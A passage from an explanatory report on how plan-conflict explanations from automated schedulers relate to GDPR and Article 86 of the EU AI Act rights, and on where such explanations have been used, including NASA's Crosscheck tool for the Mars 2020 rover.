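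Exclusions meet these requirements only in part. A conflict gives the affected person a specific claim to dispute, which is more useful than a formula. But it describes the plan space, while the court asks for the procedure that produced the decision. If the planner ranked Nadia below Omar because of her sickness record, the conflict between their requests would be true but would omit the information she is entitled to. Conflicts also concern wishes rather than personal data. The court's suggestion is closer to the methods that look for a change to the initial state. From these, Nadia could learn, for instance, that a licence for larger vans would have changed the result.

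A conflict can also reveal too much, since the answer to Nadia discloses Omar's request. Under the court's ruling on similar clashes of interest, a company that wants to withhold trade secrets or other people's data must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests. Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria* describes this as a closed procedure where trade secrets are involved. Certificates could help here, because the authority could check the claimed impossibility against the full model without showing the model to the other side.

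The GDPR right covers decisions based solely on automated processing, so it may not apply when a manager examines several plans and chooses one, which is how the conflict tools are meant to be used.

#### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also covers decisions that people make based on an AI system's output. It applies to most kinds of high-risk system listed in Annex III, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on a person who considers it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can demand clear and meaningful explanations of the system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The article applies only where other EU law does not already provide this right.

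A conflict could reasonably count as one of the main elements of a decision, but it does not explain the system's role. To explain that role, the firm would have to tell Nadia whether the manager saw alternatives, who set the hard goals and whether anyone could overrule the plan. The article might apply to a planner that allocates work, because Annex III covers some employment systems. A single Saturday shift would hardly be significant enough for the article to apply, but a rota that makes it impossible to keep the job might be.

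The starting date of Article 86 is unclear. The EU amended the Act in July 2026, and the changes took effect on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Cuatrecasas's *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* says that the date for high-risk systems in fields such as employment moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* says that the new dates concern Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so it seems to have applied since 2 August 2026. But the rules that define high-risk systems are in the postponed part, and it is uncertain whether anyone can rely on Article 86 before those rules apply.

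### Where people have used such explanations

None of the applications reported so far was built to meet these legal duties. All are for operators or analysts, and most are still at the research stage. Eifler and colleagues suggested in 2020 that a global explanation could give security analysts an overview of possible attacks on a computer network, but they did not build such a tool.

Neither the interviews that Fouilhé and colleagues held at a manufacturing company nor the prototype for diverting Airbus flights is evidence of routine use.

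Space missions inspired much of this research. The 2022 paper by Eifler and colleagues on constraint relaxations, co-written by a scientist at NASA's Ames Research Center, opens with the example of planning the next Mars rover mission, but its experiments use benchmark tasks.

A related tool for the Mars 2020 rover, Perseverance, came much closer to daily use. In *Using Explainable Scheduling for the Mars 2020 Rover Mission* (2020), Agrawal, Yelamanchili and Chien describe Crosscheck, which shows mission staff why the scheduler left out an activity and which constraints they could relax to fit it in. They present it as part of the baseline for operating the rover. Its explanations are weaker than exclusions in one respect, because the scheduler can leave out an activity even when a schedule that includes it exists. The scheduler places activities in order of priority and rarely revises earlier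 choices.
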